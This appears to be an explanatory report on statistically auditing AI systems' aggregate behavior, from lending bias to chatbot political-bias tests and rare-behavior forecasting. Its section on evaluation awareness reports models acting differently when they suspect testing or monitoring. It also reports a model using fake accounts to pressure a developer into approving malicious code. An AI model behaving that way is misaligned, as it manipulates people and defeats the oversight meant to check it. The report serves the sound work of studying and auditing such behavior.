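# Auditing the Aggregate Behavior of AI Systems for Governance

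## What it means to audit a model's overall behavior

An audit of an AI system systematically evaluates it against criteria set in advance. The criteria may concern how a company built the system, what data it used, or how the system behaves once people rely on it. Audits of aggregate behavior examine what a system tends to do over thousands or millions of cases. Many public rules depend on these tendencies, for example whether a lender turns away one group more often than another or how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

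Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide on personal loans, and the model declines an applicant, who asks why. The bank correctly tells her that debt payments take up 45 percent of her income, and that the model would have approved the loan if they took up less than 40 percent. A regulator, meanwhile, wants to know whom the model tends to decline. The applicant's explanation hardly helps with that, because it covers only her application and others very close to it. The regulator still wouldn't know how many people the model declines, whether it declines women more often than men, or whether the debt limit screens out reliable borrowers from one group in particular.

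In explainable machine learning, a local explanation accounts for one prediction and a global explanation accounts for the whole model. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, treats the two as compatible, since an analyst can work toward a global picture by collecting many local explanations. But the analyst has to choose which predictions to explain, and this raises all the statistical problems of sampling. A single explanation may also be dishonest. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) compares a remote model to a bouncer who gives everyone he refuses a plausible reason. One guest cannot tell whether the reason is the real one, but two guests who compare notes may find that he admitted one and refused the other on grounds that applied to both, a sign of possible discrimination.

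Both questions came up in one lending case. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025), in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, alleged that the lender Earnest had sent applicants inaccurate notices about why it turned them down. It also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups, and that one variable, the average default rate at an applicant's school, penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. These remained allegations when the case settled. Even if every notice had been accurate, an applicant could have learned that her school's default rate counted against her but could not have seen the alleged racial pattern.

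A larger audit shows that such a pattern can be hard to see in any single case. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 loans that an American online lending platform made in 2019. The platform's model used neither race nor gender, but loans to women earned 9.1 percent a year against 8.3 percent for men, and loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 percent against 8.3 to 8.8 percent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. If a lender prices risk accurately, returns should be roughly equal across groups, so the gaps suggest that women paid too much for their level of risk and Black borrowers too little. The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same variables. It overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated that of Black borrowers. They inferred race and gender from names, which makes the size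 of the gaps uncertain. The overcharge is visible only in the average, because a woman who repays an overpriced loan looks like any other borrower who repays.

A test of a model's overall behavior would not necessarily reveal a mistake in one specific instance, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a study of the access and evidence that audits need. If a generally fair model declines an applicant by mistake, that applicant still needs an explanation and a remedy.

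### Policies, reference populations and behavior rates

A model's policy is the pattern that links its inputs to its outputs or decisions across many cases. The term does not refer to a company's written rules. A lender may have a written rule against considering age, yet use a model whose policy disfavors young applicants.

Auditors seldom describe a policy in full. They pick one behavior, such as declining an application, and a set of inputs called the reference population, such as all the applications a bank received last month. They then measure the behavior rate, which is the share of those inputs for which the model shows the behavior.

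The rate depends on the population as much as on the model. Suppose two bank branches use the same lending model, which declines 10 percent of applicants with a long credit history and 40 percent of those with a short one. Each branch receives 1,000 applications. At the branch in a retirement town, 800 applicants have long histories. The model declines 80 of them and 80 of the other 200, for an overall rate of 16 percent. At the branch beside a university, only 300 applicants have long histories. The same model declines 30 of them and 280 of the other 700, for an overall rate of 31 percent.

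A behavior rate without its reference population is therefore incomplete, and a rate from one setting may not predict the rate in another. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, warns that a system may appear free of discriminatory outcomes in laboratory tests and still produce them in actual use. A rate can also change over time because the population changes. If the bank starts to advertise to students, its decline rate will rise without any update to the software.

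Comparisons between groups have the same structure. Cen and Alur write a requirement as a function g of the model f, and the model complies when g(f) is zero or less. For a rule that two groups' approval rates may differ by at most η, the function is

g(f) = |E[f(x) | group 1] − E[f(x) | group 2]| − η

where f(x) is 1 if the model approves applicant x and 0 if it declines, and E stands for the average over the reference population. If the model approves 84 percent of one group and 78 percent of the other, and the rule allows a gap of 5 points, then g(f) is 0.01 and the model fails. Other requirements concern the worst case, for example that no output from a given set of inputs may exceed some level of harm. A low average rate cannot establish compliance with a rule like that, because one bad output is enough to break it.

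### Sampling error, confidence intervals and significance

An auditor usually sees only some of the cases in the reference population, and a sample rarely matches the whole population exactly. If the true decline rate is 16 percent, a random sample of 400 applications should contain about 64 declines, but it may contain 57 or 71 by chance. Statisticians call this difference sampling error.

A confidence interval puts a range around the estimate to allow for chance variation in the sample. For an observed rate r in a sample of n cases, the usual 95 percent interval runs from r − 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n) to r + 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n). With 64 declines in 400 cases, the interval is about 12.4 to 19.6 percent. The 95 percent means that if auditors drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four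 times as many cases. The interval accounts only for chance, so if the auditor drew the sample from the retirement town and wants to know about the university branch, adding cases will not correct the estimate.

Statistical significance concerns only whether chance could easily have produced a difference. Suppose the model declines 64 of 400 men and 88 of 400 women, or 16 and 22 percent. If the true rates were equal, samples of this size would show a gap of six percentage points or more only about 3 percent of the time. Most researchers call a result significant when that figure is below 5 percent, so this gap is significant. If the model instead declined 16 of 100 men and 22 of 100 women, the percentages would be the same, but chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time, so the result would not be significant.

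That second result does not show that the model treats men and women alike, because the 95 percent interval for the gap in the smaller sample runs from about 5 points in women's favor to 17 points against them. With several million applications, even a gap of a tenth of a point can be statistically significant, so an auditor has to judge separately whether a significant gap is large enough to matter.

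Small samples can show a disadvantage for the wrong group. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts whether people on parole will reoffend. In their data, Black people were at a true disadvantage of 7 points relative to White people. More than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people, and 25 percent of samples of 500, showed a disadvantage for White people instead. Some of that variation arose because the simulation also retrained the model on 100 random splits of the data. Even so, an auditor might well accept 500 or 1,000 records as ample.

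Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test and connect it to the legal idea of a burden of proof. The null hypothesis is what the auditor presumes unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. If the null hypothesis is that the model complies, the auditor carries the burden, and the company has a reason to hand over as little data as possible, because a small sample seldom justifies a rejection. If the null hypothesis is that the model does not comply, the company has to supply enough data to show otherwise. Because a test cannot confirm its null hypothesis, an auditor who presumes compliance cannot report "statistically significant" proof of compliance. The significance level is the rate of false alarms that the auditor will tolerate. Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. An auditor who makes twenty independent comparisons at the 5 percent level should expect one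 false alarm even if the model treats every group identically.

### What an auditor can observe

The evidence an auditor can gather depends on what access the company gives. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Cen and Alur liken this to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. Black-box access lets the auditor try cases that have not yet arisen, test a system before its release, and reuse the same test after the developer has rebuilt the model. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because the results come from the model that the company will use. Black-box tests cannot show what the developers intended or how carefully they worked. They also do not supply the reference population, so the auditor who writes the inputs has to know or guess what real inputs look like.

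Decision records fill that gap. They contain people's actual applications and the resulting decisions, though the auditor cannot use them to test a new case. Zaccour and colleagues distinguish tables of totals by group, individual records that include the model's outputs, and individual records without them. An auditor with only the last type must build a replica of the model and audit the replica. In the simulations, accurate tables based on several thousand people gave dependable estimates even with random noise added to protect privacy. Individual records became misleading when a company removed an important variable and the auditor had to query the model without it.

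White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term gray-box for partial access, such as seeing the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs. How much either kind of access adds depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with varying gaps between two groups, and trained other networks to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the estimating network was reasonably large. Access to the classifiers' inner layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A gap between groups is the difference between two average outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed, and the number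 of queries limits how accurate the estimate can be.

The result was very different when Goyal and colleagues simulated a company that answers some queries with the model's response to another input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no outputs detected the substitutions no better than by guessing, however many queries the audit used. An auditor with internal (white-box) access did better. The classifiers had only five input variables each, far fewer than a commercial lending model, so the exact figures may not carry over. The reason for the contrast should still apply, and it supports the wider case for white-box access wherever an auditor cannot trust the company's answers.

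Training data is indirect evidence of a model's behavior. It can reveal, for example, that a group hardly appears in the data. Cen and Alur consider it only suggestive, because developers can train many different models on the same data, and those models may differ in accuracy and fairness. They say the same of the training procedure, though it can reveal a cause of the model's behavior. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen this weighting could have questioned it early, but would have needed the system's outputs to measure its effect.

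In practice, an auditor's access depends on where they work. Internal teams may see everything about how a model was built, while outside researchers usually work from its outputs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outsiders and users often observe behavior that never appears in controlled tests, so no one has a complete view. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers still control outside access to the most advanced models. Auditors of hiring software told Groves that getting data was their greatest obstacle.

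### Kinds of evidence and who uses them

Auditors get the most direct evidence about a policy by sending a model a set of test prompts and counting how often a behavior appears. They can also count it in real use or, before release, in a deployment simulation, where the new model writes its own replies to real past conversations. With records of past decisions, auditors can compare groups, often using an impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favorable decisions by that of the most favored group. In a matched-application test, researchers submit applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name. Interpretability methods summarize what a model computes internally across many inputs. Auditors can also ask a model how it behaves, and some researchers now train models to answer accurately.

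In lending, regulators are the most frequent users of such evidence. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators in American finance. Financial regulators routinely send examiners into lenders, whether or not anyone has complained, and interviewees named these examinations, ahead of private lawsuits, as the main reason their firms test models for disparities. Business customers also have an interest in this evidence, since an employer that buys screening software cannot check the vendor's assurances from a sales brochure.

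Courts and equality bodies may work with much less information than an examiner has. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights assessed a tax authority model that flagged suspected fraud in childcare benefits. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the institute had only tables of correct and incorrect decisions by gender and could not query the model, yet its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. Journalists and academic researchers often have to arrange their own access. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores that a program called COMPAS had given to criminal defendants, and reported racial disparities in the program's errors. The program's maker and several academics disputed the analysis. Zaccour and colleagues attribute such disputes largely to auditors' poor access to data.

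## Estimating how often a model does something from test prompts

An auditor with only black-box access can still estimate how often a model shows a behavior. The auditor defines the behavior, chooses prompts, collects and grades the model's replies, and reports the share that show the behavior, with a margin of error. Political slant in chatbots is a useful example because several groups have measured it in different ways. It also matters in practice because a 2025 executive order made political neutrality a condition for language models that US federal agencies buy.

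### Defining the behavior

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a test that uses pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask the model to defend the Democratic Party's health policy and the other to defend the Republican Party's. The model is even-handed on that pair if the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It would score low if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. Anthropic separately counts how often replies acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses.

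OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead scores each reply on its own, from 0 to 1. The score rises if the model dismisses the user's viewpoint, amplifies the user's slant, presents political opinions as its own, covers only one side of a question that has several, or refuses without good reason. A chatbot that amplified every user's views, whether left or right, could therefore do well on Anthropic's main measure and badly on OpenAI's.

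Other researchers measure a model's political position rather than how it treats users. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models predict votes on parliamentary motions and compared the predictions with the parties' actual votes. This shows which parties a model resembles, but a model could resemble one party and still write equally good essays for all of them.

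The definition also has to specify how to count responses in which a model declines to take part. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested whether models treat countries alike when asked about international conflicts. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the question's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 and 14.2 percent of pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8 percent. Excluding those pairs substantially lowered both models' bias scores. An auditor can defend including or excluding them, but should decide before seeing the results.

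### Choosing prompts and collecting replies

Anthropic combined 150 political topics with nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, funny stories and requests for evidence, to make 1,350 pairs. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts by wording each of 100 topics in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. In both cases the prompt set is the reference population, so the results describe the model's behavior on those prompts.

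In OpenAI's tests for political bias, its models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, both older models, and bias scores about 30 percent lower for the GPT-5 models. When it applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, it estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of replies showed any sign of political bias. This figure is a share of replies, while the others are scores on OpenAI's scale from 0 to 1, so they are not directly comparable. The traffic figure is low partly because few conversations concern politics, so it is little help in estimating how biased the replies are when a user does ask about immigration. It could also still mean up to 100,000 biased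 replies in every billion.

Small changes in wording can matter as well. Researchers often give language models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) gave it to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of instructions, answer formats, option orders and other details. Most of the models leaned toward the libertarian left on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all strongly affected their scores. The result of a single run therefore depends on the format of the questionnaire as well as on the model. Averaging over many formats gives a better estimate, and the spread across formats shows how reliable that estimate is.

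The auditor also has to decide whether to test a model with a system prompt, the standing instructions that developers often place ahead of every conversation. In its comparison of even-handedness, Anthropic tested Grok 4, Llama 4 and its own models with their system prompts, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Anthropic also found that system prompts can appreciably change even-handedness, so its ranking applies to those particular configurations and may not match what users of each product experience.

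A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some auditors collect several replies per prompt. This helps them estimate how the model behaves on each prompt, but it adds less information about the overall rate than one might expect from the number of replies. Suppose a model always shows a behavior on 10 of 100 prompts and never on the rest. Ten replies to each prompt produce 100 cases in 1,000 replies, yet the auditor has sampled only 100 prompts. For a fixed budget, new prompts usually improve the estimate of the overall rate more than repeated ones.

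### Grading the replies

People can grade a few hundred replies, but larger tests usually rely on a language model to do the grading. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models tested. It graded Gemini 2.5 Pro as even-handed on 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 on 96, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94, GPT-5 on 89 and Llama 4 on 66.

To check for favoritism, Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the same replies. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of individual verdicts about even-handedness, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on 94 percent. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the GPT-5 and Claude graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 passed some pairs of replies that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one reply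 was polite and neutral but never did what the user asked, and in others, one side received a clearly more persuasive answer. The graders had the same instructions but in effect applied different definitions of even-handedness. Llama 4 had the worst score, and its score also depended most on the choice of grader.

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, since two graders can share a mistake and one grader can repeat its own. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four model graders repeatedly check whether the output of two human-resources applications followed instructions. The graders gave the same verdict more than 99 percent of the time, but their stated reasons often changed. On tasks such as checking a word limit, a grader would return the same verdict while reporting different word counts, and its most common reason appeared in as few as 19 percent of runs. Shergadwala recommends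 using ordinary code for anything it can check and model graders only for questions of meaning and tone.

An auditor who knows how often the grader errs can correct for it. The true positive rate is the share of replies with the behavior that the grader flags, and the false positive rate is the share of replies without it that the grader flags anyway. The flagged replies are a mixture of both:

observed rate = true rate × true positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

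Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a grader flags 2 percent of replies as partisan, with a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. The corrected estimate of the partisan rate is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1 percent. Although the grader wrongly flags only 1 in 100 nonpartisan replies, these replies are so much more common than partisan ones that they make up nearly half of those flagged.

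When the behavior is rare, the correction depends heavily on the grader's false positive rate. If that rate were 0.5 percent, the corrected estimate would be about 1.7 percent, and if it were 2 percent, the estimate would be zero. The auditor has to estimate the grader's error rates from a sample of replies carefully labeled by humans, which introduces sampling error. If the grader wrongly flags 5 of 500 replies that don't show the behavior, the 95 percent interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent. That is too wide to tell whether the behavior's true rate is near 2 percent or zero. The labeled replies should also come from the model under test, since a grader may be less accurate on another model's style.

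### Standard errors and related prompts

The standard error of a rate r measured on n samples is √(r(1 − r)/n). This is the typical size of the rate's sampling error, and the usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the rate. For an even-handedness score of 95 percent on 1,350 pairs, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,350), or 0.6 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 93.8 to 96.2 percent.

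That calculation treats all 1,350 pairs as independent, but they are not. Nine pairs share each topic, and about 150 share each type of task. A model with a one-sided view of gun control may fail several of the gun control pairs, and a model that writes jokes about only one party may fail the joke pairs on many topics. After the first few results from a template, further results from it are partly predictable and so add less information.

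Statisticians adjust for this using the correlation between cases in the same cluster. If each cluster has m cases and the correlation is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With nine pairs per topic and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the factor is about 1.8, so the standard error rises from 0.6 to 1.1 points and the 1,350 pairs give about as much precision as 400 independent ones. Large clusters can raise the standard error more, even when the correlation is weaker. With 150 pairs per task type and a correlation of 0.05, the standard error would be 1.7 points, about the same as with 160 independent pairs.

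The adjustment can change whether a difference is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored two points higher than Claude Opus 4.1. That gap would be significant if every pair were independent, at about 2.7 times its standard error, but not with the assumed topic correlation of 0.3, which reduces it to 1.4 times. Comparing the two models pair by pair would be more precise, because both answered the same prompts. Still, Anthropic sensibly concludes that the top four models are about equally even-handed. Llama 4's score is almost 30 points lower, a gap far too large for clustering to explain.

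An auditor can avoid guessing the correlation by computing the rate within each template and measuring how much those rates vary, but this is reliable only if there are many templates. If the auditor wants to draw conclusions about only the nine task types tested, their selection adds no sampling error, but if they are meant to represent everything users might ask, nine is a very small sample.

### When no cases appear

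Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 prompts and the model never shows the behavior. The auditor can still find the highest rate that could plausibly have produced no cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives p of about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. With no cases in 3,000 trials, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. The standard error formula is unsuitable here because it gives zero, which would wrongly suggest that the true rate is certainly zero.

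A rate just below that limit could still mean nearly 1,000 cases per million uses. The rule also assumes independent trials and a perfect grader. If the grader catches only 90 percent of real cases, the limit rises to about 0.11 percent. If the 3,000 prompts come from 30 templates, and the template alone decides whether the behavior appears, the auditor has run only 30 independent trials and the limit is about 10 percent.

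Measuring a rare behavior precisely takes far more replies than ruling out a common one. The relative standard error of a small rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of cases found, so 500 cases give a relative error of 4.5 percent. For a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 replies, finding 500 cases takes about 50 million replies. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) collected that many for each of 20 prompts, which was feasible only because it used a very small model and replies of at most 50 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words).

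Xun and colleagues then tested ways to obtain examples with less computation, such as instructing the model to show the behavior, adding a steering vector to its activations, or training it on examples. Instructions and steering vectors required little computation, but produced replies considerably different from the model's natural ones. Training on natural examples produced closer replies, but needed around a million or more samples to outperform the other two methods. An auditor can therefore provoke a rare behavior to show that it is possible, but the provoked examples may differ from what users would encounter, and they do not directly measure how often the behavior occurs.

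### Forecasting rare behaviors

An ordinary test records only whether each query produced the behavior, but a query that produced a safe reply once might produce a harmful one if sampled a thousand more times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead uses each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the behavior. An auditor can estimate this by sampling many replies to the query, or can calculate the probability of one specific harmful text directly if the developer gives access to the model's output probabilities.

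A few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities often account for most of the danger, and a large deployment is likely to include worse queries than a small test did. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by roughly the same factor. To forecast, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then fit a straight line relating those scores to log n and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

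Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold step, it falls to about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce the behavior about 1.7 percent of the time, although a test with one reply per query would probably have found nothing.

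The same probabilities determine the chance that at least one reply in a deployment is harmful. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ and each query receives one reply, that chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply, it is about 63 percent, so a deployment can be likely to produce a harmful reply even when each query is very unlikely to elicit one.

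Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They also tested whether various system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as the tests. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the worst query were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make an unsafe release look safe.

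The forecast assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. This may hold for a developer who samples last month's traffic, but people who try to misuse a model change their methods when one fails. The forecast also assumes that the pattern among the ten highest scores continues far beyond them, and with only ten values, chance can change the slope of the fitted line. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific text rather than of any harmful answer, though a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies had similar success. Nobody has checked the forecasts in these experiments against billions of queries, because that would require the test that the method is meant to replace.

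### Stopping early and adapting the test

Ordinary significance tests assume that the auditor decides in advance how many cases to test and how to choose them. In many audits, these decisions are made along the way. An auditor may notice weak answers about one topic, try more prompts on it, and stop once the problem seems clear. An auditor who runs an ordinary test after every reply and stops at the first significant result will eventually get a false alarm, even if the model meets the standard.

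Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts by presuming that the model meets a minimum standard in every subgroup above a certain size, such as 5 percent of the population. The auditor then takes an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the next case, drawn from a subgroup of the auditor's choice, will be a failure. The payouts are set so that, if the presumption is true, the stake is not expected to grow, whatever the auditor bets on. Ville's inequality guarantees that, in that case, the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore stop when the stake reaches 20 and report a failure, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, however the cases were chosen.

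For example, suppose the standard is 90 percent acceptable replies and the auditor bets that the true rate on some topic is 70 percent. Each unacceptable reply multiplies the stake by 0.30/0.10, or 3, and each acceptable reply multiplies it by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. If the model exactly meets the standard, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which is 1. Four unacceptable replies out of nine would raise the stake to about 23, enough to reject the presumption.

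Zhou and colleagues applied the method to a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, with agreement ranging from 58 to 100 percent across categories. An automated auditor that wasn't given the categories still learned to focus on those with low agreement. In their experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after about 20 cases.

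A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. The method can also return a pass, meaning that the auditor's strategy did not find a failing subgroup, but only after the auditor has used up a budget of cases fixed in advance. In simulations, models with a failing subgroup often passed when the auditor used a weak strategy. A pass supports the claim that the model is sound everywhere only if the strategy would eventually have found any failure that existed.

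This kind of audit also doesn't estimate an average rate, because the auditor has deliberately looked for bad cases. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a related method for estimating averages that also reduces the cost of grading. Several model graders assess every case, and people check only some of them. The chance that a person checks a case depends on what earlier checks showed about the graders, so the procedure records that chance and weights the results accordingly. The resulting interval is valid no matter when the auditor stops.

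### Evaluation awareness

All of these methods deal with error from too few cases, badly chosen cases or an unreliable grader. The most serious threat to test-based rates, though, is that a model may recognize that it is probably being tested and behave differently as a result. The test would then measure how the model behaves when it suspects a test, and adding prompts would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

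In some tests, models now commonly recognize that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. The figure does not measure how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated, or how often it changed its behavior.

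Other figures for evaluation awareness are much lower, largely because they measure something else. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives a figure of about 29 percent for Mythos Preview, a still earlier model, but it counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The three figures do not form a trend, because the rate of evaluation awareness, like that of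 any other behavior, depends on the definition and the set of prompts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily act differently because of it. If it behaves just as it would in ordinary use, the measured rates are accurate even if it identifies every test. Another model might rarely mention tests in its written reasoning and still behave better in them. A model could also behave worse in tests, since one that takes a scenario for fiction may be more willing to do something harmful in it. cheema mainly criticizes Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 for giving almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size, even though the 43 percent figure concerns awareness that influenced a choice.

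During a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. A lower rate of misbehavior in the test is consistent with both explanations, but only better training would make the model safer in use.

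When a model recognizes most tests, the results also give very little evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 test cases, the model suspects a test in 96 percent of them, and it never misbehaves. By the rule of three, its overall rate of misbehavior in the test is below about 0.3 percent. But it suspected nothing in only 40 cases, and no failures in 40 cases shows only that its rate of misbehavior when unsuspecting is below about 7 percent. Even those 40 may be unusual, perhaps because they were simpler or had less at stake. Because the cases may differ in these ways, an auditor cannot measure the effect of awareness just by comparing the cases where a model suspected a test with those where it did not.

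An experiment is more informative because it can vary what the model believes and hold everything else constant. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) tried this with GPT-5.2. They ran 100 debates about machine consciousness, each between four copies of the model, and told the copies different things about who was watching. They measured change in register, or style of language, by how much the variety of words grew between the first and last rounds. Variety grew by 24.9 percent when the copies were told that university researchers were evaluating them, 20.6 percent when told that nobody was observing, and 17.7 percent when told that they had an audience that was not evaluating them.

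This is weak evidence that observation changes behavior. The difference between observed and unobserved debates was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and only the difference between evaluated debates and those with a passive audience was. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report two separate runs of the experiment, but the averages for three of the four repeated conditions match to a tenth of a percentage point. Given how much individual debates varied, independent runs should have differed by a point or two, so the repetition adds little confidence. The researchers also told the model that it was being observed, so the study does not show whether it would have noticed by itself. Finally, a richer vocabulary is very different from the behaviors that concern regulators.

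UK AISI's work on monitoring provides more direct evidence (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). According to a Chinese news report on that work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models sometimes changed their behavior depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluation awareness makes evaluations less valuable as evidence, and that it will become harder to detect because more capable models should be better at hiding it.

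An auditor can at least report separately how often the model appeared to suspect a test and how much that suspicion affected its behavior. The report should also explain how the auditor counted suspicion. Counting is harder when an automated tester can rewind a conversation and try again after the model voices suspicion, because one scenario may then include both a suspicious and an unsuspicious version. To estimate the effect, the auditor can run matched versions of the same scenarios with and without obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names or implausibly convenient evidence, and compare the behavior rates. A difference in rates means that these signs affect the model's behavior. If the rates are the same, the model may be behaving consistently, or it may have recognized both versions as tests. That second possibility is one reason to use real past conversations in a deployment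 simulation instead of invented scenarios.

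## Measuring behavior in real use and in simulated deployment

Test prompts measure how often a behavior occurs on requests the auditor chose. A company that stores its chatbot's conversations can instead grade the replies in a random sample of them to estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use. OpenAI used this kind of sample to estimate political bias in ChatGPT traffic.

### What usage records cover

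The auditor still has to decide whether to sample conversations or replies. *Clio* (2024), which describes Anthropic's tool for studying conversations with its Claude models, reports both methods. In some analyses, Anthropic sampled whole conversations, giving each the same weight. In others, it sampled individual replies and kept the conversations they came from, which gives long conversations more weight. If one conversation in ten contains 20 replies and the rest contain one, long conversations make up 10 percent of a sample of conversations but about 69 percent of a small sample drawn by reply. A behavior that appears mainly in long conversations will look far more common in the second sample, though both figures are correct for the different populations they describe.

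Usage records also omit some users. Anthropic's samples for Clio excluded its Teams and Enterprise products and customers with zero-retention agreements. Companies may also exclude users who have opted out of having their data used to improve models. Suppose a behavior occurs in 1 in 1,000 sampled conversations, but the sample misses a fifth of all use, where the rate is 5 in 1,000. The overall rate is then 1.8 in 1,000, and a larger sample of the other four-fifths would not reveal the difference.

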